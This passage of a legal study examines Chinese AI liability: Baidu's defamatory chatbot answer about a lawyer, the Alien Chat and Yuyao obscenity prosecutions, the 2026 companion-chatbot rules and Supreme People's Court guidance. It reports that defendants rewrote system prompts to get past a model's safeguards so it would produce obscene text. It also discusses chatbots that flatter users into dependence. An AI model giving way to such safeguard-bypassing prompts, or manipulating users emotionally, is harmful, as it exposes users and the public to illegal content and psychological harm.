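The court ordered Baidu to apologise to Li in writing but awarded no compensation. The reported reasons for refusing compensation were that AI was at an early stage and that Baidu had taken remedial measures. Neither has much to do with Li's losses. They would make more sense as reasons for finding Baidu not at fault, a conclusion the court had already rejected. If the judges had followed the Beijing ruling on Yin's voice, they could have ordered an apology without finding fault.

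Chen Kun 陈坤, a law professor at Nanjing University, told Legal Daily that the restraint leaves AI companies valuable room to make mistakes and improve. MLex's *Nanjing appeal court holds China AI provider liable for hallucinated defamation* (2026) similarly describes the ruling as holding providers accountable without imposing strict liability. Because of that restraint, Li got only a letter of apology for two years of effort. Baidu missed the ten-day deadline, and Li received the letter only after asking the court to enforce the judgment. By 22 September 2026, Baidu had applied for a retrial.

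Li also found that Baidu's chatbot no longer answered questions about him. When a Red Star News reporter asked who he was, the chatbot replied that it had found no relevant content, though it answered questions about other lawyers. Blocking a name is an easy way to keep a false statement from recurring, but it also removes true information about the person and everybody who shares the name. A lawyer depends on clients being able to find him, and Li is considering another lawsuit.

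### Why Baidu lost and the chatbot company won

Legal Daily quotes Xu Minchuan 徐珉川, a law scholar at Southeast University, who argues that a defamatory statement of this kind is a high-risk output that Baidu could have guarded against. The argument is persuasive because a company can recognise an answer that links a named person to a crime and check it more carefully, even though it can't list every fact about every university campus. Zhang Linghan 张凌寒, Fang Huiying 房慧颖 and other scholars propose such a system, in which everyday information gets lighter checks and anything about crime is checked against authoritative databases or several independent sources.

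Notice probably mattered too, though how much is less clear. Li's letter went out three days before the false answer he recorded, so it cannot have identified that answer, but it did notify Baidu that its search pages were linking a particular lawyer to crime.

The most important practical difference is that only Liang could guard against the chatbot's error, having seen the warnings and being able to check the university's website. Li was not the intended reader of the answer about him. A notice that AI makes mistakes may lead some readers to doubt the answer, but it does not let the person described correct it, and a client who quietly chooses another lawyer will not tell Li why. The Hangzhou court's second grade of duty therefore does little for people whom a chatbot describes to others.

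A Shanghai case that the Supreme People's Court publicised shows a limit of the higher duty. An AI search engine had returned a link to pirated television series on a third party's cloud drive. Qilu Evening News 齐鲁晚报, in *AI搜索引擎搜出盗版视频，平台是否担责？*, reports that the provider was not liable because it displayed content from public web pages, could not automatically recognise the infringement, and acted effectively once it knew. The engine had linked to someone else's material, whereas Baidu's engine had combined two unrelated sources into a new statement.

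### Reputation claims and the need for a reader

Cheng Xiao's article supports the Nanjing result on its main point. He argues that an output is the provider's own act, since the provider shapes it through the data, the algorithm and the model, and that the provider therefore cannot rely on the notice rule. Other scholars give more weight to providers' limited control over individual answers. The Supreme People's Court has since created a nationwide notice rule for such claims.

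Cheng Xiao's analysis of publication would have made Li's case harder. Reputation is what other people think of someone, so a false statement damages it only if a third person learns of it. He concludes that an answer shown only to the person it describes is not normally a publication. He rejects the American argument that public access to the system is enough, because users phrase their questions differently and the answers vary. He makes an exception where others have seen the statement or probably could, for example because the claimant is well known. A claimant who spreads the answer himself cannot blame the provider.

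Li found the answer by searching for himself. His case can still satisfy this test because Baidu was recommending the question, so other people had quite likely clicked on it. A person who finds a similar falsehood in a private chat, after a long series of unusual questions, would struggle to meet the test. Screenshots from a friend or a client would be much better evidence than the claimant's own.

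For answers based on a web search, Cheng Xiao would treat the provider somewhat like a newspaper that reprints a story, with a duty of reasonable verification under Article 1026 of the Civil Code. The provider would meet that duty by giving a genuine web address that supports its statement, even if the page is wrong, but would be negligent if it cited a page that does not exist. Baidu's answer falls between these cases, because the linked judgment was apparently genuine but concerned another man. The test must also require the source to be about the right person, because otherwise a provider could defend almost any confusion of names by producing a link.

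The wording of the question also matters. If a user asks for a story in which a named man commits a robbery, the result is fiction, and only someone who passes it off as true defames him. But if the user asks what crimes the man has committed, an invented robbery is a false statement of fact. Baidu's argument about Li's search terms fails because a question that assumes a conviction does not ask the system to invent one.

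A person can ask for a correction under Article 46 of the Personal Information Protection Law even when an error does not harm their reputation, such as when a chatbot calls a full professor an associate professor. Zhu (2026), in *The Study on Infringement Liability for AI-Generated Incorrect Personal Information*, lists the unclear scope of the protected rights among the obstacles to suing over false personal information in general.

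### Wrong medical and legal answers

The Hangzhou ruling does not prevent people from suing over bad advice. Suppose a general chatbot tells a man with kidney disease that a certain painkiller is safe for him, and he ends up on dialysis. Health is a protected right, so he does not face Liang's difficulty with pure economic loss. Medical records can prove the injury, and a saved conversation would help show that he relied on the answer. He would win if the app had given no warning when he asked about his health, or if it lacked safeguards that its competitors had.

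But if the app displayed the warning and used the usual methods, he would probably recover nothing, however wrong the answer was. Article 506 of the Civil Code voids any term in the user agreement that excludes the provider's liability for his injury. The provider would not need such a term, because the warning would be evidence that it had taken care. The King & Wood Mallesons lawyers consider it an open question what precautions providers owe to minors, the elderly and mentally vulnerable users who suffer actual harm.

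Someone who receives bad legal advice has a weaker claim. If a chatbot tells a dismissed worker that she has three years to seek arbitration, when the limit is generally one year, her loss is purely economic. She would have to prove that the provider broke a duty, that she would otherwise have filed in time, and that she would have won.

Judge Xiao advises the public to treat chatbots as aids to writing and searching, and never as an authority or a substitute for their own decisions. That is sensible, but people ask chatbots about medicine or law largely because they cannot judge the answers themselves. The accuracy standard also depends on industry practice, so if every provider skips an effective but expensive check, none of them is careless under that standard. Xue Jun 薛军, quoted in 浙江法治报, considers it unrealistic to hold developers responsible for the accuracy of everything their models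 generate, but adds that they cannot use this as an excuse to neglect their duties. A court could apply this view by considering what a provider could reasonably have done for a risky question, as well as what its competitors were doing.

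## The criminal case and the 2026 rules on companion chatbots

A companion chatbot plays a character, such as a friend or a lover, and talks with the same user for weeks or months. In the campus case, the Hangzhou court said it would expect more care from such services than from a general chatbot, but it had no reason to explain what that care would involve. Criminal courts and regulators have since been more specific. A Shanghai court sent the makers of one companion app to prison, and in April 2026 the CAC and four other agencies issued rules for these services.

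### The instructions behind Alien Chat

The Alien Chat app offered young people intimate companionship and emotional support. Police detained two of the people behind it in April 2024 after a user reported the app, and the service closed. In September 2025, the Xuhui District People's Court convicted them both of producing obscene materials for profit and sentenced one to four years in prison and the other to 18 months.

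The case depended on how the company had instructed its model. According to the trial findings in Yangtse Evening Post 扬子晚报 (2026), *“国内首例AI服务提供者涉黄案”二审宣判*, the defendants connected the app to a foreign language model. They then wrote and rewrote the system prompt, the standing instructions that a company places before every conversation, until the model's moral limits no longer stopped it from continuously producing obscene text. They launched the app in June 2023 and promoted it with a ranking of popular characters and rewards for their creators.

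By the time of the arrests, the app had more than 116,000 registered users, about 24,000 of whom had paid a total of RMB 3.63 million (about US$510,000) for memberships. Police experts examined 12,495 chats by 150 randomly chosen paying users and classed 3,618 of them, or 29%, as obscene. The obscene chats involved 141 of the 150 users. The sample excluded free users, but the results make it hard to argue that the sexual content was a rare accident.

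Yicai Global's *China's First AI Pornography Case Is Adjourned at Second-Instance Trial* reports that, according to the trial court, the defendants had trained the AI to produce obscene content and so played a decisive role. "Trained" is imprecise here, because a system prompt does not change the model, and whether the model obeys the prompt depends on how its developer trained it. A defendant could therefore argue that the foreign developer's weak safeguards, or the users' own messages, were the main cause of the obscene content. The appeal court adjourned its first hearing, on 14 January 2026, to consider whether to hear from experts on the technical question.

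### Producing, disseminating, or both

The authorities kept changing their minds about the offence. Beijing News 新京报 (2026), in *国内首起AI开发者涉黄获刑案二审宣判，罪名微调、刑期不变*, traces the accusations against one of the defendants:

| Stage | Offence |
|---|---|
| Police open the case | Illegal use of an information network |
| Police detain the defendant | Producing obscene materials for profit |
| Prosecutors approve the arrest | Producing and disseminating; illegal use of a network |
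| Police hand over the file | Producing; illegal use of a network |
| Prosecutors bring charges | Disseminating |
| Trial court, September 2025 | Producing |
| Appeal court, 3 December 2026 | Producing and disseminating |

It is hard to say that anyone has "disseminated" text in a private chat, because the only reader is the user who asked for it. The trial court avoided this problem by convicting the defendants only of producing, which requires no audience. The Shanghai First Intermediate People's Court restored "disseminating" to the charge, so it evidently did not accept that privacy rules out dissemination. Neither newspaper gives the court's reasons.

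One possible reason is that the company sent obscene text to a great many people, even if each read a different conversation. A pornographic website also serves its visitors one at a time, but it sends them all the same film, whereas each Alien Chat conversation was new and depended partly on what the user typed. The public ranking of characters supports the court's result better, because through it the company drew strangers to characters that other users already liked.

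The change did not affect the sentences. Article 363 of the Criminal Law sets the same penalties for producing and disseminating: up to three years in prison in ordinary cases, three to ten in serious ones, and more in the most serious. A court also may not increase a sentence when only the defendants appeal.

The trial court's use of the Interim Measures is more questionable. According to Yicai Global, the court cited them to support the view that providers bear a producer's responsibility for generated content. But the "producer" in Article 9 is a regulatory category, and the Chinese word differs from the one for "producing" in the Criminal Law. As a departmental rule, the Measures cannot define a crime, and they took effect two months after the app launched. The evidence about the prompts supports the conviction much better because it shows what the defendants themselves did.

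### The Yuyao image case

A second prosecution, in the city of Yuyao, rested on similar evidence. Legal Daily's *“训练”AI模型输出淫秽图片牟利，开发者获刑* (2026) describes a group of six led by Zheng, formerly a core AI programmer at a large games company. They used rewritten system prompts and other techniques to bypass a model's safeguards, and created character cards that steered users towards sexual conversations. Paying users could turn these conversations into pictures. The service opened on a foreign platform in January 2025 and produced more than 370,000 still images and 6,000 animated ones, but earned only US$24,000.

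The defendants pointed out that users had chosen the characters and typed the requests. The court answered that users could act only within a framework the defendants had built, and that the defendants had substantial control over the outputs. It convicted all six of producing obscene materials for profit. The sentences ranged from three years and one month to three years and ten months, with fines, and nobody appealed.

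Zhu Zhanglin, the judge in charge of the case, believes sentencing should distinguish public distribution from closed interaction, and mass production from generation on request. Zhu also believes judges should give less weight to picture totals that are high only because a machine makes pictures at the press of a button. Under this approach, a companion app's provider still commits a crime if it set out to produce obscene material in private chats, but the privacy can reduce its punishment.

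Both prosecutions involved people who deliberately removed safeguards to make money. A provider whose filter misses some sexual content is in a different position, because the offence requires intent. It is uncertain whether a company commits the offence if it never touches the safeguards, learns that many customers pay for sexual chats, and changes nothing. Article 286-1 of the Criminal Law covers some of these cases. It punishes a network service provider that refuses a regulator's order to correct a breach of its security duties, if illegal information then spreads widely or other serious consequences follow. Those duties must come from a law or an administrative regulation, so a breach of the CAC's own rules would not be enough.

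### From the December draft to the July rules

The CAC published draft rules on human-like AI services on 27 December 2025 and took comments until 25 January. Huanqiu 环球网 (2025) reprinted the draft in full. The final version, the Interim Measures for the Management of Anthropomorphic AI Interactive Services ("the companion rules"), came out on 10 April 2026 and took effect on 15 July. The law firm City-Yuwa (2026) translated it into Japanese as *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法*.

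The companion rules apply to services for the public in China that imitate a person's character, thinking and way of communicating to provide continuous emotional interaction. They do not apply to customer service, question answering, work assistants or educational tools that involve no such interaction. Like other departmental rules, they add to the general duties in the 2023 Interim Measures.

| Subject | Draft | Final rules |
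|---|---|---|
| Services covered | Emotional interaction | Continuous emotional interaction, with listed exclusions |
| User who speaks of suicide | A person takes over the conversation and the provider contacts the family | The provider intervenes and contacts the family; no human takeover required |
| Minors | Companionship allowed if a guardian consents | No virtual partners or relatives for minors |
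| Older people | No imitation of their relatives | No such ban; guidance and clear warnings |
| Training models on conversations | Separate consent needed | Separate consent needed only for sensitive personal information |
| User who poses a serious safety risk | Restrict the service and report to the authorities | No such duty; the provider must restrict or stop a service that is itself unsafe |
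| Fines | None | RMB 10,000 to 200,000 |

Between the draft and the final text, the regulators became much stricter about children and gave way on most of the requirements that would have cost companies money. The change for older people is harder to classify. The draft would have barred a widow from talking to a chatbot that imitated her late husband, even if she wanted to and understood what it was. The final text permits this and encourages companionship services for the elderly, but leaves her more exposed to services that use a familiar voice to sell her things.

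The fines are small compared with the RMB 10 million available under the Cybersecurity Law, but the CAC had little room to set them higher. A 2021 State Council notice caps fines created by departmental rules at RMB 100,000, or RMB 200,000 (about US$28,000) where people's lives or health are at stake and harm has resulted. The companion rules set their maximum fines at these two limits. As under the 2023 Interim Measures, penalties in higher-ranking rules take precedence.

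### What a companion may not say or be designed to do

Article 8 repeats the usual bans on political, obscene and defamatory content and adds several that make sense only for a service that has a relationship with its user. A companion chatbot must not encourage, glorify or hint at self-harm or suicide, verbally abuse users, or coax private information out of them. It must not give minors content that could lead them to copy dangerous behaviour. The provider must not flatter users so much that they become emotionally dependent and their real relationships suffer, or manipulate them psychologically into unreasonable decisions.

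The ban on flattery will be difficult to apply. People choose companion chatbots partly because the chatbots are agreeable, and no single compliment is unlawful. A regulator would have to look at the pattern of a chatbot's replies over months, or at the design of the service. Article 10 helps because it forbids a provider to make addiction, psychological control or the replacement of social contact a goal of the service. Internal documents showing that a provider rewarded a team for keeping lonely users online longer would be good evidence of such a goal.

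Providers must tell users clearly that they are talking to an AI. If a user shows signs of excessive dependence, the provider must repeat this conspicuously, for instance in a pop-up window. After every two hours of continuous use, it must also remind the user of the time, though an adult can dismiss the reminder and continue for as long as they like. When a user asks to leave, the service must stop promptly and may not prolong the conversation, so a character may not beg the user to stay.

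Providers may not offer minors virtual partners or relatives, even with a parent's consent. Children under 14 need a parent's or guardian's consent for any other human-like service. Providers must take effective steps to identify minors and switch them to a special mode, in which guardians can receive safety alerts, see a summary of use, block characters and limit spending. They must also give users a way to object, because an adult who writes like a minor may be misidentified.

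### When a user is in danger

Suppose a man's messages to a virtual friend become frantic. Article 13 requires the provider to promptly produce replies that calm him and encourage him to seek help. If he then writes that he has collected enough pills to kill himself, that is a clear sign of danger to life, so the provider must intervene, for example by offering assistance, and promptly contact his guardian or emergency contact. The same duty applies if he is suffering a major financial loss, such as one caused by a romance fraud.

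The provider needs a phone number to make that call, so Article 12 requires users to register and supply necessary information such as their age and a guardian or emergency contact. The draft had called for contacts only from minors and older people. The rules don't specify what the provider should do if the number is false, or if the contact is a husband the user has described as violent.

False alarms will be common because real emergencies are rare. If 100,000 people use a service in a day, 20 of them are suicidal, and the software detects 18 of those but wrongly flags 0.5% of the other users, it will raise about 500 false alarms. Calling a relative each time would be intolerable. The rules require that the danger be clearly shown, so a provider can check first, probably by having an employee read the conversation. A careful provider will therefore still need staff on duty at night, even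 though the final rules no longer require a person to take over.

### Security assessments

A provider must assess its service and send the report to the CAC's provincial office when it launches a human-like service, adds such a function or changes it significantly through new technology. The same duty applies when the service reaches a million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users, and when there is a risk to national security or the public interest. Because a launch already requires an assessment, the user thresholds mainly make growing companies repeat it. Alien Chat, which grew to 116,000 registered users, would have needed an assessment under these rules at launch, before it had any users.

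The assessment must include how the provider handled its training data, how it recognises and responds to users in crisis, how long people use the service and how old they are. App stores must check that the assessment has been done before they list an app.

### Privacy, vagueness and cost

A company has to monitor what users say to notice that one is in distress, and people tell a companion chatbot things they would tell nobody else. The rules require providers to protect privacy during this monitoring, forbid them from passing conversations to third parties without consent or a legal basis, and let users copy and delete their chats. These protections limit what happens to a conversation after the software has read it, but not the reading itself. The Personal Information Protection Law also allows a company to process personal data without consent where a legal duty requires it or a life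 is in danger.

The final text reduces the problem a little by asking providers to identify safety risks, whereas the draft required them to assess users' emotions and degree of dependence. But providers still have to act on signs of dependence, and one that ignored them would have a weak defence. More seriously, users might stop mentioning suicide to an app if they know it may telephone a parent. Providers could publish how many calls they make and how many were justified, which would help show whether the calls save more people than are harmed because users stay silent.

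Lawyers and scholars have mostly complained that the rules are vague. Jia Weiheng 贾维恒 and Long Jiwei 龙继伟 (2026), of the law firm Han Kun, said the term "emotional interaction" in the draft might need further clarification. The regulators responded by adding the word "continuous" and the exclusions. These changes settle whether the rules cover a bank's help desk, but not whether they cover a general assistant that remembers its users and comforts them several nights a week. Dong Huijuan 董慧娟 and Wang Bin 汪彬 (2026), in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, still find the definitions unsatisfactory. They also want separate duties for direct and indirect providers, which would help a small app that cannot alter the model it rents. And they would consider users' mental condition when deciding who is vulnerable. The special protections currently depend on age, so a healthy 70-year-old gets more of them than a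 severely depressed 40-year-old.

SESEC, a European project that monitors Chinese standards, expected national standards to supply the missing detail, since a general rule can hardly set numerical thresholds for how human-like a service is. Until those standards appear, each company has to decide what counts as dependence.

Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?* predicted that turning the draft into working compliance measures would be "extremely difficult", and gave the minors' mode as an example. The final rules dropped the human takeover, which met part of this objection. A CAC official, quoted in Fudan University's *Using Institutional Safeguards to Prevent the Risks of Artificial Intimacy* (2026), presented the rules as a way to both regulate the industry and promote its sound development. For a start-up, though, the assessment, age checks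 and night staff cost about the same with a thousand users as with a million.

### Effects since July

Some companies have withdrawn companions altogether. Fortune (2026) reported in August that a ByteDance app was directing users of its former companion service to another ByteDance app that specialises in characters and stories. Many users complained. Some deleted the app, and others loaded their old conversations into rival services to try to recreate a partner. The right to copy one's chats makes this easier, but the user's attachment then moves to a company that may be less careful. Angela Huyue Zhang told Fortune that the government had a strong incentive to tighten control, given the psychological harm seen in the United States, but doubted that the rules would do much to stop the business.

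In April 2026, before the companion rules applied, regulators disciplined one companion app, Maoxiang, over missing AI labels. The new rules give regulators more ways to supervise these apps, including annual reviews of the assessment reports and on-site inspections.

The companion rules will probably matter in civil courts too. They protect users themselves, whereas the person harmed in the bookkeeping app case was a celebrity whose likeness users had copied. If a provider reads that a user has collected pills but contacts nobody, and the user dies, the family can cite a rule written to prevent such a death. Breaking that rule is far better evidence of fault than the missing label was in the Ultraman case. The family would still have to show that a call would have made a difference, and the company holds the conversation logs they need to show it.

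## The Supreme People's Court's 2026 opinions on AI disputes

By the summer of 2026, courts in Guangzhou, Hangzhou and Nanjing had ruled differently on a provider's duties when its system produces something nobody at the company chose. On 7 September, the Supreme People's Court published national guidance for such disputes, *最高人民法院关于依法审理涉人工智能纠纷案件的意见* (2026) (the "2026 Opinions"), which took effect the same day.

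The Opinions are numbered Fafa (2026) No. 10. The prefix Fafa marks them as a policy document, since judicial interpretations have the prefix Fashi. Zhao writes in *China sets a judicial benchmark for AI disputes* that such documents have significant practical authority. A judge who reads the Civil Code differently from the Opinions breaks no law but risks reversal on appeal. Higher courts can also take over a lower court's case if the ruling would set an important rule, as Liu Xinyuan 刘新源 (2026) reports in *以人为本智能向善*, an article in the Supreme People's Court's newspaper, People's Court Daily.

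In the same newspaper, Jiang Peishan 姜佩杉 (2026) describes the drafting in *技术不是“免责牌”，人工智能提供者需承担更多社会责任*. A group formed in 2025 studied the AI questions that judges most often sent to the court's internal advice service, the rulings in its case database, and foreign law. The adjudication committee, the court's highest decision-making body, then reviewed the draft line by line. Some of its members wanted to curb AI companies' "impulse to profit" and make them take more responsibility for safety.

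### Fault as the default rule

Under Article 3, the ordinary fault rule in Article 1165 of the Civil Code applies to harm done with AI, unless a law expressly provides for strict liability or presumes fault. Where the law presumes fault, the defendant has to prove that it was not at fault. The Personal Information Protection Law presumes fault when companies mishandle personal data, so a person may have an easier claim if a chatbot reveals their home address than if it damages their reputation.

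Judges decide whether a company was at fault by considering the setting in which people use the AI, the AI's autonomy and transparency, and the possible risks and their reach. They also consider what the developer or provider did to prevent infringements, what was technically possible, and how far the user could foresee and control the harm.

Article 3 assigns no weights to these factors, and some can count for or against a finding of fault. A highly autonomous system leaves its provider less control over any single output, which suggests less fault. But a company that releases a system it cannot control has reason to take more care beforehand. Fang Jianzhong 方建中 (2026), a professor at Hangzhou Dianzi University, notes in *用司法为人工智能系牢“安全带”* that the standard for fault is still hard to apply.

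The reference to technical possibility may be the most useful part for claimants. The Hangzhou court measured accuracy against the market average, but under Article 3 a judge can ask whether a better check was feasible, even if no competitor used it.

### Notices about harmful answers

Article 7 concerns generated content that harms personality rights, such as reputation and privacy. Its heading calls on courts to be "prudent" in finding generative AI providers liable. The article distinguishes content that a system produces by itself from content that a user maliciously induces.

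Suppose a chatbot falsely tells patients that a surgeon, Dr Wang, lost her licence for operating while drunk, and no user tried to elicit the claim. She sends the provider a notice, which must contain preliminary evidence of the infringement and her real identity. Unlike a post, a chatbot's answer usually has no web address, so she would be wise to include a screenshot showing the question, the date and the product. She also needs evidence that the claim is false, such as a letter from her hospital.

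The provider must then promptly take "necessary measures", such as stopping the generation of the infringing content. If it does, it owes her nothing under Article 7, even if some patients have already gone elsewhere. Otherwise, it is liable for the harm.

| | Content the system produces by itself | Content a user maliciously induces |
|---|---|---|
| Liable from the start | Nobody under Article 7 | The user |
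| When the provider becomes liable | It fails to act promptly after notice | It fails to act promptly after notice |
| Measures the article lists | Stop generating the content | Stop generating the content; block the prompts |
| Civil Code provision it cites | None | Article 1195 |

The user's liability does not depend on notice. If a student tricks a chatbot into writing a classmate's "confession" to theft and posts it, the student is liable for all the harm. If the provider then ignores the classmate's notice for a month, Article 1195 makes the provider jointly liable with the student for the additional harm, and the classmate can claim that part in full from either of them. Article 7 does not define malice. A user who asks a leading question because he believes a rumour is probably not malicious, so the provider's liability would depend on the rule for content the system produces by itself.

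It is less clear how much the provider owes Dr Wang if it ignores her notice. For content the system produces by itself, Article 7 makes the provider liable for "the harm caused", not only the additional harm. Read literally, that could include patients she lost before she complained. A narrower reading, covering only the additional harm, fits the court's reasons better. The Beijing News commentary *最高法为AI划红线，划出创新的确定性* (Cheng Zijiao 程子姣, 2026) reports the explanation given by Zhou Jiahai, head of the court's research office, that a provider cannot know in advance what users will type, or predict, review and intercept so many outputs one by one, but can and should act once it has a notice.

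Article 1196 of the Civil Code also lets a user whose post an online platform has removed challenge the notice by replying that the post was lawful. No user posted the chatbot's answer, so nobody will object if a convicted fraudster sends a notice calling a true report of the conviction false. The provider has to judge the evidence alone, and blocking a true answer usually does it less harm than leaving a false one up.

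Providers cannot rely on Article 7 in every personality rights case. Under Article 4, it is an infringement to create a recognisable digital likeness of someone without consent and use or publish it, or to train on someone's voice and produce a recognisable copy. Article 4 does not require notice. A company that chooses a singer and builds a talking copy of her is itself the infringer, as was the software company that sold Yin's voice.

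### Why the red-flag rule still applies

No article in the Opinions covers a provider that knows about a harmful output but has received no notice. In Sun Mantao's 孙满桃 (2026) Guangming Online article *开源创新能有多大容错空间？*, Beihang University law professor Zhao Jingwu reads Article 7 as making a provider liable only when it has failed to take necessary measures in time. If only notice triggered the duty to act, a provider that learned from a newspaper that its chatbot accuses a mayor of taking bribes would not have to act until the mayor notified it.

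The adjudication committee did not accept that result. Jiang reports the committee's view that companies cannot take the profits without the responsibility, and that courts may apply Article 1197 of the Civil Code, the red-flag rule, to providers that ignore an obvious likelihood of infringement. The drafters also addressed the point in their published explanation. The Opinions did not need a separate article for this because a policy document cannot override a provision of the Code.

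Article 1197 applies when a user infringes through the service, as when someone maliciously induces false statements. If a model's answer to an innocent question includes a made-up criminal conviction, no user has infringed. To hold the provider liable, a court would have to extend Article 1197 by analogy or find the provider negligent under Article 1165.

Good examples of a red flag would be press coverage, a series of complaints from people other than the victim, or an app whose most popular template undresses people in photographs. One obscure falsehood among millions of answers hardly qualifies.

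### Producer or intermediary

In Article 7, the court also takes a position on the disputed question of whether a provider is a content producer or an intermediary. According to Jiang, the drafters found generative AI infringement similar enough to ordinary online infringement to justify applying the safe harbour by analogy. Xiong Qi had already proposed this for copyright, but Cheng Xiao rejects it in reputation cases because he considers the output the provider's own act.

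Cheng Xiao's side has a good argument from the purpose of the safe harbour. When a platform escapes liability for the period before a notice, the victim can still sue whoever wrote the post. If a model invents the statement, there is no author to sue, so the victim is left to bear the loss from that period. Zhou would presumably reply that a provider should not pay for something it could not have prevented.

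The producer and intermediary positions are closer than their names suggest, because a producer is also liable only if it was at fault. They differ when a provider negligently skipped a feasible precaution, such as checking answers about crime, before anyone complained. The provider would be liable for the resulting harm as a producer, but as an intermediary only if there was a red flag.

The drafters rely on analogy, which a court needs only where a rule does not apply directly. This implies that they do not regard generative AI providers as ordinary intermediaries. The provisions on injunctions also list AI service providers separately from network service providers. The court seems to have applied one rule for intermediaries to AI providers without deciding how to classify them.

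This could matter if Baidu gets its retrial of the Nanjing case. Baidu can now argue that the lawyer's letter was not a notice about the false answer, because he sent it before he recorded that answer. The lawyer could reply that the letter was at least a red flag.

### What it takes to stop a model repeating a falsehood

A platform that receives a notice can delete the post, but a language model usually contains no sentence for its provider to delete. The false claim about Dr Wang may result from patterns the model learned from reports about other surgeons, lawsuits and people with similar names. Those patterns are stored in its parameters, which are often billions of numbers. The model can also answer the same question correctly ten times and make the false claim the eleventh time.

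The provider has several options:

| Measure | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Block the name | The service refuses questions and answers that contain it | Hides true information and affects people with the same name |
| Check answers | A second model looks for the false claim before the user sees the answer | Misses unusual wording and delays the reply |
| Supply a correction | The software adds the right facts to the model's instructions when the name comes up | The model may ignore them |
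| Fix the source | The search system excludes a misleading page or separates two people with the same name | Does not help if the claim comes from the model's parameters |
| Change the model | Engineers retrain it on correct answers or edit its parameters | Takes longer and can affect other answers |

A provider can start blocking, checking or correcting outputs within hours or days, while retraining and testing a model may take weeks. A provider that must act "promptly" would therefore normally start with a filter or a correction and look for the cause afterwards. If it stops at a filter, the crudest measure, it can also block accurate information, as with Baidu's chatbot, which now finds nothing about the Nanjing lawyer.

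Retraining can also correct the answer to one question but not to related ones. A model retrained to answer "Did Dr Wang lose her licence?" correctly may still name her when someone asks which surgeons have operated while drunk, or when the question is in English. It may also replace the old falsehood with a new one, such as a conviction for fraud. Her notice did not mention fraud, but after several such errors the provider would find it hard to deny that it should have known its system was unreliable about her.

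No test can prove that the claim will never return. If a model repeats it with probability p, the chance of seeing no repetition in n independent tests is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% gives n ≈ 3/p. A provider that asks 300 suitable questions and gets no false answers can be about 95% confident that the rate is below 1%. To be equally confident that the rate is below 0.1%, the provider needs about 3,000 questions with no false answers. If patients ask about Dr Wang 20,000 times a year, a rate of 0.1% would mean 20 false answers a year.

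If courts read "stop generating" as a guarantee, providers will block names, but this will miss questions that identify a person by position, such as "the head of surgery" at a particular hospital. The Guangzhou order offers a more workable standard because it covered only prompts that users enter in the normal way. Under that standard, Article 7 would require providers to stop repeating the same false claim about the same person in response to ordinary phrasings, in every language the service offers. Article 1195 supports a flexible reading, since it ties the necessary measures to the evidence and the type of service. Cheng Zijiao expects court rulings to settle what "necessary" means.

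Each provider's duty also covers only its own service. Dr Wang may have to notify every app that uses the same model, because Article 7 does not require a provider to pass her notice to the developer. An app that rents its model can filter answers but cannot retrain the model. The developer can retrain it but may never hear of the problem. Copies of the model that people have already downloaded will keep generating the claim whatever the developer does.

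### Injunctions before a judgment

A victim who cannot wait for a provider to act, or for a trial, can ask a court for an injunction. The Civil Code already allows courts to order someone to stop infringing personality rights, and Article 8 of the Opinions explains how to do so in AI cases. The applicant needs evidence that, unless the infringement stops promptly, it will cause harm that is hard to repair.

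Si Yanli, a deputy head of the court's research office, gave the example of someone who uses face-swapping to spread sexual rumours about another person. According to Liu Yan's (刘言) 2026 China Youth Daily report, *最高法发布首部涉人工智能司法裁判规则文件*, a court can order the user to stop and order network service providers and AI providers to take the necessary measures. Without an order against the AI provider, the user could make new images under another account.

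According to 央视新闻's *新闻1+1丨人工智能纠纷案件，有了裁判“标尺”！* (2026), Shen Weixing, who heads an institute on AI and law at Tsinghua University, stresses that the protection may not exceed what is necessary. A judge can easily respect that limit when the order concerns one video. For a chatbot, the judge must quickly decide whether the provider has to block a name, a claim or a type of prompt, probably with little technical evidence.

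### Copyright claims and the Guangzhou facts

Articles 12 to 16 cover intellectual property, including copyright, which Article 7 does not address. When generated content infringes a copyright, judges consider a separate list of factors: the type of service, the features of the industry, the source of the training data, how far each party took part, the measures it took and its profit. Li Jian, who heads the court's intellectual property division, said that a company's responsibility should match its control and its duty of care, and that nobody escapes liability just because an AI generated the content.

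Under these factors, the Guangzhou website would probably still lose:

| Factor | Facts of the case | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Type of service | General image generator | Slightly favours the website, which could not foresee most pictures |
| Training data | Another company trained the model | Favours the website but exposes the developer |
| Participation | Users typed a name, and the service supplied the character's whole appearance | Counts against the website and the developer |
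| Measures | No complaint channel or warning; a partial block after the lawsuit | Counts strongly against the website |
| Profit | Reportedly a members-only function, but the website denied receiving fees | Counts weakly against the website |

The missing AI label, the weakest of the three failings, should matter less than it did in Guangzhou, and the developer's role would matter more. If the claimant had also sued the developer, the court could have held it partly responsible for a model that draws Ultraman on request, and the website might have owed less than RMB 10,000.

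If a notice rule like Article 7 had applied, the website would have had a good chance of winning, because it received no complaint before the lawsuit and started blocking as soon as the court papers arrived. The claimant's best reply would have been that anyone running an image generator should expect requests for Ultraman.

Oddly, this means a cartoon's owner may recover for copying that happened before any notice, while a surgeon defamed in a chatbot's output may not recover for harm done before notice. One possible justification is that a provider can list the best-known characters in advance but not every falsehood about every person. Even so, a false accusation usually harms its victim more than an unlicensed picture harms a film company.

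The Opinions also make it easier for copyright owners to prove infringement. According to Liu Yan, the owner needs preliminary proof, for example that the defendant's AI generated the content and that the content is substantially similar to the work. A developer that denies infringement must then produce evidence about its training data, the training process and how the model runs. Under the Opinions' general rules on evidence, if a party withholds documents or data without good reason, the court may accept the other side's account of what they show.

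*最高法明确涉AI知产纠纷案件审理规则，专家详解* (An Ranran 安然然, 2026), published by the business news outlet 第一财经, quotes Xiao Youdan, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, who calls the developer's duty the most groundbreaking part of these rules. Training records would have shown whether the model in the Guangzhou case had trained on Ultraman. But the duty to produce them falls on developers, and the website was only a provider and had no such records.

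Users face a stricter rule. Someone who knows or should know of an earlier work, and uses AI to generate something substantially similar, infringes the copyright unless an exception such as fair use applies. Most people who type "generate Ultraman" know the character, so those who publish the result would have little defence. The rule also makes it easier to hold a provider liable for contributing to a user's infringement, as the Hangzhou court did in the other Ultraman case.

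### Cars, robots and other AI products

Strict liability still applies to AI products with a physical form. Sun Haoliang 孙昊亮 (2026), a vice-president of Northwest University of Political Science and Law, explains in *规则转译* that self-driving cars and similar products directly affect people's safety, while generative AI mainly produces digital information and does not itself physically injure anyone. To decide whether an AI product is defective, judges consider its nature and purpose, its ability to learn by itself and how far the user controls it.

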